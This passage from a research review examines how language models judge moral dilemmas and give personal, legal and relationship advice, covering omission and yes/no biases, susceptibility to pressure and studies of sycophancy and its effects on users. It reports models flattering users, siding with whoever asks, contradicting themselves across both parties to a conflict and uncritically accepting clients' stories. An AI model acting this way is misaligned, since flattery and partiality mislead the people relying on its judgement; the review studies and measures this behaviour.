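| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

A model answering at random would say "no" to both versions in 25% of scenarios and "yes" to both in 25%, so the difference between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned clearly towards inaction. Grok 4.3 gave contradictory answers in about a quarter of scenarios, but these were split almost evenly between the two directions.

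The test can't distinguish a reluctance to intervene from a tendency to say "no", because "no" always means inaction. The researchers also selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher, so the rates are higher than they would be for moral dilemmas in general. When they drew scenarios at random from the full pool, the average rate of double "no" answers for the eight main models fell from 30% to 17%. They did not give the scenarios to people, so their figures can't show whether these models still have a stronger omission bias than people do.

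Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with instructions. Asking the eight main models to reason step by step cut the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, but raised the rate of double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking them to state a moral principle and then apply it cut the average double "no" rate to 21%. The rate for the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49% to 90%, however, while the average for the other seven fell from 27% to 11%. Asking a model to argue against its first answer or to imagine the reversed situation made the bias worse. An operator who wants a principle applied evenly would do better to have the model state it before answering, but should check the effect on the particular model.

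### Taking "yes" and "no" apart

The answer "yes" is a particular word, usually comes first in the list of options, and affirms whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these three features separately in tests on 20 dilemmas, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, several of them released in 2026.

One part of the test uses the questions "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same act. A coherent respondent answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so half of its answers are "yes". With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "yes" about 5% of the time when the prompt listed "yes" first, and about 25% when it listed "no" first. It favored "no" and, to a lesser extent, whichever option came last. Its preference for "no" explains part of its 98.8% repeat consistency, because a model that answers "no" to almost everything will almost always repeat itself.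 Letting it reason before answering removed most of the bias.

GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, appeared almost unbiased on the same questions. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B and balanced their meaning and order. Luna now chose the affirmative option about 71% of the time, averaged across questions where affirming meant approving and questions where it meant opposing. In the "yes" and "no" version, a bias against the word "yes" had apparently cancelled out this bias toward affirming. The size of the measured bias also depended on how Huang reworded the question. When Huang recast the whole question instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the figure fell to about 56%, which could be chance.

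The newest models were not always the least biased. Claude Sonnet 5 shared Luna's preference for affirming. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at length, but several clear ones when it did not reason.

Real advice is seldom a single word, however, and the evidence is most favourable for longer answers. Huang asked 21 of the 23 configurations of these models to state their decision in their own words, and two other models then recorded what each had decided. The two agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions. The decisions also closely matched the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas, with a typical correlation of 0.87. So a model that contradicts itself on yes/no questions may still judge the case fairly consistently. These tests never changed the story itself, though, and people who describe their own conflicts vary much more than the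 final question.

Other studies have found similar effects of format. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about how closely models match people's moral views were unreliable. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025) asked models whether legal terms applied to given facts and found that changing the format of the question could lead to "wildly different conclusions". When researchers test a model with only one format, the view they report may be a result of that format.

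### Steady models that disagree with each other

Some older results are more favorable. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, a 2024 paper by Moore, Deshpande and Yang of Stanford University, tested large models on value-laden questions in different phrasings and languages. The models were fairly consistent, and in some respects more consistent than people, though they did worse on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones. Those models are now outdated, but the finding helps balance results from tests that deliberately use the hardest cases.

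Sachdeva and van Nuenen found in 2025 that models judging more than 10,000 posts from the AITA forum had moderate to high self-consistency but low agreement with one another. A person who always asks the same chatbot about a quarrel would therefore get a fairly steady verdict, and might take the steadiness as a sign that the verdict is right. A friend who asked another chatbot about the same quarrel would often get a different verdict.

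Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models agreed with each other on 70 to 79% of legal questions. This is much higher than the agreement on AITA posts, but the legal questions had only two possible answers, so two models choosing at random would have agreed half the time. AITA readers can also blame everyone or nobody, which leaves more ways to disagree. Neither level of agreement shows which model was right.

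### Changing who tells the story

Researchers can also change who narrates a question. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short accounts of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no stated reason. Half were in the first person and half in the third. They gave each account once to early-2025 versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, now superseded, and sorted the 72 replies by how they handled the ambiguity.

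The models built on the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 replies to first-person accounts (36%) and 7 of 36 replies to third-person accounts (19%). They replaced it with a different but equally confident interpretation in 3 replies to first-person accounts and 6 replies to third-person accounts. In the accounts about teachers and students, the models went along with the narrator in 4 of 9 first-person cases and no third-person cases.

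This is suggestive, but the overall difference of six replies could easily be chance. The accounts were also "comparable" rather than identical, and sometimes the question changed along with the narrator. One first-person account ended with "Am I overthinking this?", which is close to a request for reassurance, while a similar third-person account ended with "What might be going on?" Yuan and colleagues did not repeat any prompt, so they can't tell how many of the differences would have appeared between two runs of the same account. One researcher did all the coding.

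Their broader finding, which depends less on these comparisons, is that only 9 of the 72 replies (12.5%) left open what the other person meant, even though the accounts gave no way of knowing. This was a strict standard, since a reply failed if its advice assumed one interpretation. In one failed reply, Gemini recommended a direct but gentle talk with a friend who had not repaid a debt. That seems a reasonable way to find out what the friend is thinking, and many human advisers would probably recommend it too, though the researchers had no human replies for comparison. Still, a mediator told not to judge motives would break that guideline by telling a student, as Claude did, that they were "probably reading too much into it".

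### When models give way to pressure

Some prompt changes add an opinion as well as new wording. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). The models ranged from GPT-4o and the small Qwen-2.5, both superseded, to GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch then tried to shift the ratings in three ways.

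Wang and Koch first presented an argument for a particular rating on the other side of the scale. When that rating was one or two points from the model's own, the model's average rating moved 30 to 50% of the way towards it. When it was four or more points away, the average moved only 7 to 24% of the way. They see a parallel with people, who accept views near their own and reject distant ones. This pattern makes it harder to talk a model into an extreme position, but it would also make it harder to correct a model that had started out badly wrong.

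In the next test, the suggested rating stayed the same and only its supposed source changed. When GPT-4o was told that a rating it had not favoured was its own previous answer, it came to prefer that rating 91% of the time, compared with 44% when the rating was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. In a smaller test, removing the word "your" from "your previous answer" cut GPT-4o's rate from 81% to 13%. Five of the other models, most of them newer, adopted their supposed earlier answer only 12% to 42% of the time.

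This is a fairly pure failure of wording consistency, because the prompt gave no reason for the rating. It could matter in a long mediation, where a party might write "you said earlier that I should get the deposit back" and an older model might adopt that view even if it had never expressed it.

Finally, seven models each rated a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of themselves, and rated the dilemma again. The two weakest models lost confidence roughly in proportion to the number of copies that disagreed. The other five generally kept their position when two copies disagreed, and some changed it only when all three disagreed. Three of these five were more confident when one copy agreed and two disagreed than when all three agreed. When all three copies disagreed, the weaker models largely abandoned their first rating in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the stronger ones.

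A mediator between one tenant and three flatmates should respond to their reasons rather than their numbers, so the stronger models' behaviour is encouraging. But moral dilemmas of this kind have no agreed answer, and changing an answer after hearing three new arguments may be sensible. The experiment measures how easily models change their answers, but it doesn't assess whether those changes were justified.

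Wang and Koch also reworded the dilemmas without adding any pressure. Across three wordings, the models' most likely rating stayed the same in only 50 to 75% of the dilemmas. But the models' ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, so most of the shifts were probably small. A researcher who finds a one-point shift under pressure therefore needs to check how often rewording alone would produce one.

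### What averaging can and can't remove

Operators can reduce some of this variation by asking a question several times and taking the average or the most common answer. *Place Matters* (2025), a study of false statements in models' legal answers, asked every question ten times and kept the most common answer.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the error from random variation. If a model's ratings are off by *b* on average and vary randomly around that average with variance *σ*², the expected squared error of the mean of *n* independent runs is *b*² + *σ*²/*n*. More runs shrink *σ*²/*n* towards zero but leave *b*² unchanged.

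Majority voting can make a model's answers more consistent across repeats but also make a bias more visible, because the model contradicts itself more often when the question is reversed. Suppose a model answers "no" 70% of the time to both "Should I drop my claim?" and "Should I go on with my claim?" If the carpet cleaner asks each question once, he will get "no" to both 49% of the time. If he asks each one 21 times and takes the majority answer, he will get "no" to both about 95% of the time.

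Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't correct an error it makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each. On 25 of them it gave the same answer all 12 times, but four of those answers were wrong. Asking other models helps only where their errors differ, and models with similar training may well share some errors.

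Averaging over different wordings can remove biases that repeating the same question leaves in place. If a model answers "yes" to "Should I drop my claim?" in 40% of runs and to "Should I go on with my claim?" in only 20%, the comparison suggests that it leans towards dropping the claim, despite its tendency to say "no". This works only if that tendency affects both questions about equally. Rewording can't remove a bias that every version shares, such as favouring the person asking.

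## Siding with the person who asks: advice from models and from people

An adviser who always sides with the person asking will please them whether or not they are right. Friends and lawyers sometimes take the asker's side too, so researchers have compared how models and people reply to the same questions.

### How often models endorse what the user did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some prompts were general requests for advice. Others were AITA posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong. The rest were statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. (The same article reports experiments on how such replies affect the people who read them.)

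The researchers measured the action endorsement rate, which is the number of replies that explicitly affirm the user's action divided by the number that explicitly affirm or reject it. Replies that do neither don't count. If 30 of 100 replies affirm an action, 10 reject it and 60 only offer tips, the rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
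|---|---|---|---|
| General advice questions | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| AITA posts by people judged wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The article's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", by which Cheng and colleagues almost certainly mean 49 percentage points. Their chart for the general questions labels each model's bar with its difference from the human rate of 39%. The average difference is 48 points, which puts the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would put them at only about 58% (39 × 1.49), and no relative increase can be calculated for the AITA posts, because the human rate there is zero. The 49 may be the average of three such differences (48, 51 and 47), although one caption gives it for personal advice alone.

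These rates are harder to interpret because they exclude replies in which the model took no position. The median model took a position in only 885 replies to the general questions and 1,432 replies to the harmful statements, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a quarter of all replies to the general questions and a tenth of those to the harmful statements. Excluding the other replies is reasonable, since a question about how to make friends may contain no action to endorse. But it means that each model's rate is based on a different selection of prompts, and a model that commented on actions only when it approved of them would score 100%. The rates may also understate how much support users think they are getting, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

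### Readers' verdicts as a yardstick

The human rate on the AITA posts is 0% because the researchers chose posts that the crowd had condemned. Some individual readers may still have sided with the poster. If 60% of readers condemned a post, a reader picked at random would have sided with its author 40% of the time. The gap between a model and a single friend is therefore probably smaller than 51 points. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead.

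The crowd's verdict isn't necessarily morally right either. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes someone who left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. The human reply blamed the poster, saying that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o found the poster not at fault and called the intention to clean up "commendable". It may have been siding with the user, or it may apply a laxer standard to litter.

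A set of posts written only by wrongdoers also can't distinguish a fair adviser from one that blames every user. An adviser that blamed every user would score 0%, exactly matching the crowd, while a coin toss would score 50%, about the same as the models. A developer who trained a model to do well on such posts might end up with one that blames innocent people.

The earlier study dealt with this by using 2,000 posters whom readers had condemned and 2,000 whom they had cleared, so an adviser that blamed everyone would be wrong about half of them. The eight models in that study cleared 42% of the condemned posters on average, with a range of 18% to 65%. The 42% isn't directly comparable with the later 51%, because the models and the scoring differed. An adviser leans towards the asker if it clears condemned posters more often than it blames cleared ones, though this comparison still assumes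 that the readers' verdicts are correct.

### The four measures in ELEPHANT

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for social sycophancy, found a way to rely less on the crowd. They started from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. An adviser can protect a user's face in four ways:

- *Validation* means telling users that their feelings or views are understandable or right.
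- *Indirectness* means hedging or offering vague suggestions where clear guidance is possible.
- *Framing* means accepting the assumptions in a question without challenging them.
- *Moral sycophancy* means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

GPT-4o labelled whether each reply showed each of the first three behaviours. A model's score is its rate minus the rate in human replies to the same prompts. On general advice questions, models validated the user in 72% of replies and people in 22%, so the average score was 50 points. Models were also more often indirect (84% vs. 21%) and more often accepted the user's framing (88% vs. 60%). The gaps were similar on AITA posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong.

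These measures partly capture how politely a reply is worded. For example, "Have you thought about how she felt?" is indirect, but it doesn't take the user's side. Cheng and colleagues accept that such behaviour can be appropriate, depending on the person and the culture. The human replies came from online forums and earlier research, where strangers have little reason to be gentle, so a counsellor's replies might have scored much closer to the models'.

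A model can do well on one of the four measures and poorly on another. GPT-5 was one of the least morally sycophantic models, yet it accepted the framing of both parties to a conflict in 81% of pairs. The ranking of models also depends on the kind of sycophancy tested. Gemini was the least sycophantic model overall in these tests but the most sycophantic in SycEval, which tests agreement with users' factual claims.

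### The same conflict from both sides

Of the tests in these studies, the moral test comes closest to measuring cross-party consistency. The researchers took 1,591 AITA posts in which readers had judged the poster not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. Models then judged each version separately, answering only whether the narrator was in the wrong.

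In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who has told her "you know nothing". In the flipped version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini sided with the daughter both times. GPT-4o told each of them that she wasn't wrong.

| Verdict on the cleared party's version | Verdict on the other party's version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not wrong | Wrong | Consistent, and agrees with readers |
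| Wrong | Not wrong | Consistent, but disagrees with readers |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | Contradiction in the asker's favour |
| Wrong | Wrong | Contradiction against the asker |

The moral sycophancy score, which is the share of pairs in the third row, averaged 48% across the 11 models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15%, GPT-5 22% and GPT-4o 40%, while the seven open-weight models ranged from 49% to 68%. Cross-party consistency is the share of pairs in the first two rows, so it averaged at most 52%, and less if the models also blamed both narrators in some pairs.

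Impartial advisers contradict themselves too, as Adviser Y did in the worked example. If such an adviser is right with probability *p*, it clears both narrators with probability *p*(1 − *p*), because it must be right about one and wrong about the other. Adviser Y would score 9%, and an adviser that only guesses would get the highest possible score, 25%. Random error can't explain an average of 48%, which is far above that limit. But random error could explain the scores of the three best models, because an impartial adviser that was right 82% of the time would also score about 15%.

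The test relies less on Reddit's verdicts than a test built from posts that Reddit condemned. A model with unusual moral standards could disagree with Reddit about every conflict and still score zero, provided that it blamed the same person in both versions. But the test still depends partly on the crowd's judgement. The models, unlike AITA readers, had no option to say that nobody was at fault. An adviser who thought that both mother and daughter had behaved forgivably would have to clear each of them, and would look like a sycophant. Asking about both parties in each version would distinguish leniency from partiality, because a lenient adviser would also clear the absent party.

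An adviser that blamed every narrator would also get a perfect score on this test, although its cross-party consistency would be zero. Reporting the fourth row of the table alongside the third would fix this.

In a five-week student project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) audited the flipped stories and found that 52% had lost important details in the rewriting. If the rewrite leaves out the worst thing the mother did, the model may be right to clear her based on the story it was given. Using only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, so the average of 48% is probably too high. A drop of that size would still leave it well above the 25% limit. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before answering, cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for the ordinary DeepSeek V3.

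### Scores for models released in 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the ELEPHANT tests on four newer models, using AITA posts and flipped pairs. They tested each model through its API, the interface programmers use, and in the consumer app that most people use. Almost all earlier studies used only the API. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

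| Model | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |

These are raw rates, with no human rate subtracted, so they can't be compared with the 2025 scores. They also combine manners with moral verdicts. Still, social sycophancy had clearly not disappeared by 2026, and three of the four models showed more of it in the app than through the API. Companies add instructions and other software to their apps, often to make the conversation warmer, but Klem and Peters could not tell which feature caused the difference.

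DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, clearing both narrators in 82.3% of pairs through the API and 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters suggest that the app's steadier judgement may reflect Chinese culture's emphasis on social harmony. That seems doubtful, since the same company's model had a far higher rate through the API. The app's lower rate may also mean that it blamed more narrators overall, rather than that it judged more consistently.

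Klem and Peters sent every prompt to the apps three times. In 91.4% of cases, all three runs matched on whether the model had cleared both sides. Most of the contradictions were therefore stable, like Adviser X's, and asking again would rarely have revealed them.

They used the same automatically flipped stories, so Wang's criticism applies to these results too. None of the four is its developer's newest model.

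### A client's story in a lawyer's memo

Researchers can use court records to check whether a legal adviser has shown independent judgement, because a judge has already decided which parts of the client's story to accept.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 461 published cases from China and the United States. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believed them, in everyday language, and another as the court found them. About 69% of the facts in an average case were in dispute. A model playing the lawyer interviewed a simulated client, who knew only the first version, for up to ten turns and then wrote a memo analysing the case.

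The fact coverage score is the share of the facts that the model collected. The fact resolution score is the share that its memo handled correctly, by keeping sound facts and correcting or questioning the others. GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, scored 84% for coverage but only 58% for resolution. Its overall legal reasoning score, which also covers how well it dealt with the legal issues, was 0.562 out of 1.

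In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts, and the interview supported everything in its memo. Yet it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and resolved none of the legal issues. It had accepted the client's theory of underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus. In another case, the client gave short, evasive answers about a photograph published online, and Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's claim, such as that the person in the photograph was identifiable.

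Zhang and colleagues call this legal sycophancy. Both cases fit the description, but the gap between coverage and resolution is weaker evidence of it, because a model that knew too little law would show the same gap. Pressure from clients also doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Models did nearly as well with clients who challenged them as with cooperative ones. They did worse with clients who deferred to them or held back information, which suggests they didn't question clients well enough.

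A stronger test would have the model interview the opposing party as well. If it told both sides they had a good case, poor legal knowledge alone would be a less convincing explanation. The study includes no scores for human lawyers, who may also accept too much of a client's story.

### Advice that raters prefer to the crowd's

A model can lean towards the asker and still give useful advice. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, compared four replies to each of 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline: the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources, counselling and fitness training. They didn't know who had written each reply.

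The raters ranked both models' replies above both Reddit comments, even though they could often tell which replies came from a model. The models' lead grew when raters judged which advice would do the most good over the following months, so the raters were not just rewarding a pleasant first impression.

The raters also judged whether each reply was "more focused on pleasing the individual than offering objective guidance". GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on this measure. How the models compared with Reddit is less clear, because Kumar and colleagues describe the models' replies as both better and rated higher on all six measures, but a higher rating on this one is worse.

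These results contradict the findings on conflicts less than they may seem to. Someone who asks how to stop wasting the evening already admits to a problem, and usually there is no other party to treat unfairly. The person needs encouragement and a clear plan. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that the raters were less expert than the label "expert" suggests. The raters qualified through the jobs they reported on a recruitment website, and they didn't have to live with the advice.

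### Hesitating to tell people to leave

Research on relationship advice more directly challenges the idea that models simply back the user. Tom van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models with the top comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. The models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The study used word lists to measure features of each reply, including a "leave ratio" based on language about leaving and staying.

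The ratio was 0.58 for the Reddit comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. On 153 posts, many about controlling partners or infidelity, at least 70% of the comments used the language of leaving. For these posts, the ratio was 0.87 for Reddit and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the models. The models also urged users to consider their partner's point of view far more often than the Reddit commenters did.

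One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her grocery trips. The top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano described her frustration as understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

That reply validates her feelings without backing her against her husband. In ELEPHANT's terms, it scores high on validation and indirectness. An action endorsement rate might miss it, because it neither approves nor rejects leaving. It may still be poor advice, because if the woman's account is accurate, asking her to negotiate with the man who controls her could put her at risk.

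The study's explanation is that models recognise harm but hold back from directing people to act, however clear the case. The figures only partly support this. From the full set of posts to the 153 clearest ones, the models' average leave ratio rose by about half, from 0.30 to 0.46, as did Reddit's, from 0.58 to 0.87. The models therefore did respond to the seriousness of the case, though from a much lower starting level. Reddit's ratio on the 153 posts was also bound to be high, because those posts were chosen for their comments about leaving.

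Reddit is not a neutral standard either. Its voting system favours blunt, confident replies, and its readers often assume that the person asking has the money and freedom to leave. The study by van Nuenen therefore uses the forum for comparison without treating its advice as correct. An adviser who has heard only one side of an ordinary quarrel has good reason to be more hesitant than Reddit's users to recommend a break-up.

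The models were cautious partly by default. When the prompt asked them to answer as a commenter on the forum would, their gap with Reddit in recommendations to leave shrank by 38%. But their replies became even more validating relative to Reddit's, so a model whose recommendations move closer to people's won't necessarily validate the person asking any less.

### When affirmation helps

Clinicians affirm people on purpose. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 22 mental health experts, including some trainees, how they would respond to ruptures, moments when the relationship between a client and a therapist comes under strain. In the 21 written scenarios, clients talked to a chatbot and, for example, dismissed its suggestions or complained of making no progress.

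The experts often chose to validate the client's defensiveness, invite the client to talk about their feelings, or clear up a misunderstanding. Validation here means acknowledging why someone might be guarded or annoyed. The therapist can do this without agreeing that the client was right, and it keeps the conversation going so that the therapist can explore the problem.

ChatGPT 5.4 also favoured validation, choosing it in 10 of the 21 scenarios. Gemini 3 most often proposed changing the task or goal, in 11 scenarios. The experts rated the models' responses as only moderately effective, criticising their timing, depth and fit with the context. They thought the models often moved to solving the problem too soon. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which had to pick one strategy and write one reply, while the experts could describe several steps.

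Counts of validating replies, like those for ELEPHANT and for GPT-4o's sessions with students preparing to negotiate, don't account for when in a conversation each reply comes. "I can see why that hurt" may help an angry person listen to the next question, perhaps about what the other party saw, but at the end of the conversation it may sound like a verdict in that person's favor.

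## Effects on people who seek advice, and records of real use

To find out whether affirming replies harm anyone, researchers have given people different kinds of advice and measured what they thought or did afterwards. Counting the replies doesn't show this, because someone might enjoy the praise and apologise anyway, or might drop a friend because a chatbot agreed the friend was at fault. The AI company Anthropic has also analysed records of real conversations with its chatbot, Claude.

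### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues, who found that models endorse users' actions far more often than people do, also tested how this endorsement affects the people who receive it. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from AITA. Reddit's readers had blamed the person whose role participants took, while GPT-4o had sided with that person. Participants didn't know either verdict. Each read one reply, which either endorsed their actions or agreed with Reddit's readers. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

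Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing something about themselves. The table compares those who received endorsement with those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
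| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

In the live chat, people's average rating of how much they were in the right was about 4.2 after the chatbot disapproved and 5.2 after it endorsed them. Their average willingness to make amends was about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after endorsement. A single conversation evidently made a difference, but even people whose chatbot endorsed them were, on average, slightly more willing than unwilling to make amends.

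The smaller effects in the live chat are not surprising, because people know a lot about their own quarrels, whereas participants in the imagined conflicts had only a short description and one reply. It is also harder to tell whether the effects in the live chat were harmful. No crowd had judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and apologised or admitted fault in 75% of them after disapproving replies and 50% after endorsing ones. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though participants did not have to send what they wrote. Endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference, but Cheng and colleagues did not vary this separately.

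Neither a warm, human-like style nor a statement that an AI had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People trusted a reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement of the conflict about as much. Operators therefore can't rely on a less warm tone or an AI label to remove the effect.

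A more explicit warning doesn't seem to do much either. In a follow-up study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always treated their actions as justified. For some, a banner throughout the chat warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot a little less than people who saw no banner, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

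The warning may still have a small benefit. The results are compatible with it reducing people's feeling of being in the right by up to 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each one ten of 30 decision tasks from economics and related fields, such as dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

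For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving the stranger little or a lot. They then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. One version's prompt imitated ordinary consumer chatbots, and the more sycophantic version's prompt also told it to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

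If sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who lean towards generosity should become more generous and those who lean towards keeping the money should keep more, which would widen the gap between the two groups. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chatbot, so they could average it across tasks.

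| Condition | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between people with opposite leanings |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap by about a fifth. People on both sides moved away from their initial leanings by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot, so sycophancy removed most of the movement that the ordinary chatbot produced.

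This surprised researchers in the field. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Three tasks offered only two options, and any added randomness there makes the groups more alike, because someone who chose the more generous option can only switch to the less generous one. When the researchers replaced those choices with confidence ratings, the average narrowing fell from about 0.21 to 0.13.

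A narrower gap also isn't always an improvement, since a chatbot that talked everyone into the same bad investment would narrow it too. In tasks with a correct answer, however, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. In the other tasks, people became more confident that they had chosen well, but this is weaker evidence of a benefit because flattery could also make them more confident.

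Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its tendency to agree with them. About 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments still went against the user, and people who know about this tendency can discount the rest. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, which supports this explanation. But frequent users may differ from other people in other ways, so the explanation remains tentative.

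### Why both results can hold

The two teams made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and everyone in their experiments received one or the other. The live chat results could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them more self-critical, or both. If people who discussed their conflict with nobody would have rated themselves 4.2 for being in the right, endorsement caused the whole difference. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, disapproval caused all of it.

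In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, people stayed closer to their starting position after advice from the more sycophantic of the two chatbots than after advice from the other. Cheng and colleagues also found that more sycophancy makes people less likely to reconsider. The two studies could disagree only about whether a typical chatbot is worse than no advice, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

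Another experiment suggests that disapproval may account for part of the effect in the live chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people considering conflicts. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However, blame and perspective-taking differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise. Neutrality is also an imperfect baseline, because people often take a neutral reply as approval.

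The tasks also differ in how much a chatbot can contribute. In a tax problem, it can point out a rule that the user has overlooked. In a quarrel, it gets almost all its information about the facts from the user, so it is less able to correct them. It can still ask what the other person might say, but it is unlikely to do so if it has been instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified.

Personal stakes probably matter too. Someone who has shouted at a sister has past conduct to defend, unlike someone deciding how much of $3 to give away. Conlon and Schwardmann found as much narrowing in moral tasks as in the others, so moral content alone doesn't explain the difference. But none of their tasks asked people whether they had behaved badly, and they acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is involved.

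The studies also measured different outcomes. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks involved real money, whereas Cheng and colleagues mainly asked people what they felt and intended. Those answers may not match what people do, since someone can feel more in the right and still apologise to keep the peace.

An experiment on real conflicts that included an unmodified chatbot and a group with no chatbot would settle much of this. Until someone runs one, the evidence supports a fairly narrow warning that people are less ready to make amends after using a chatbot that always takes their side in a quarrel than after using one that challenges them.

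### Which advice people prefer

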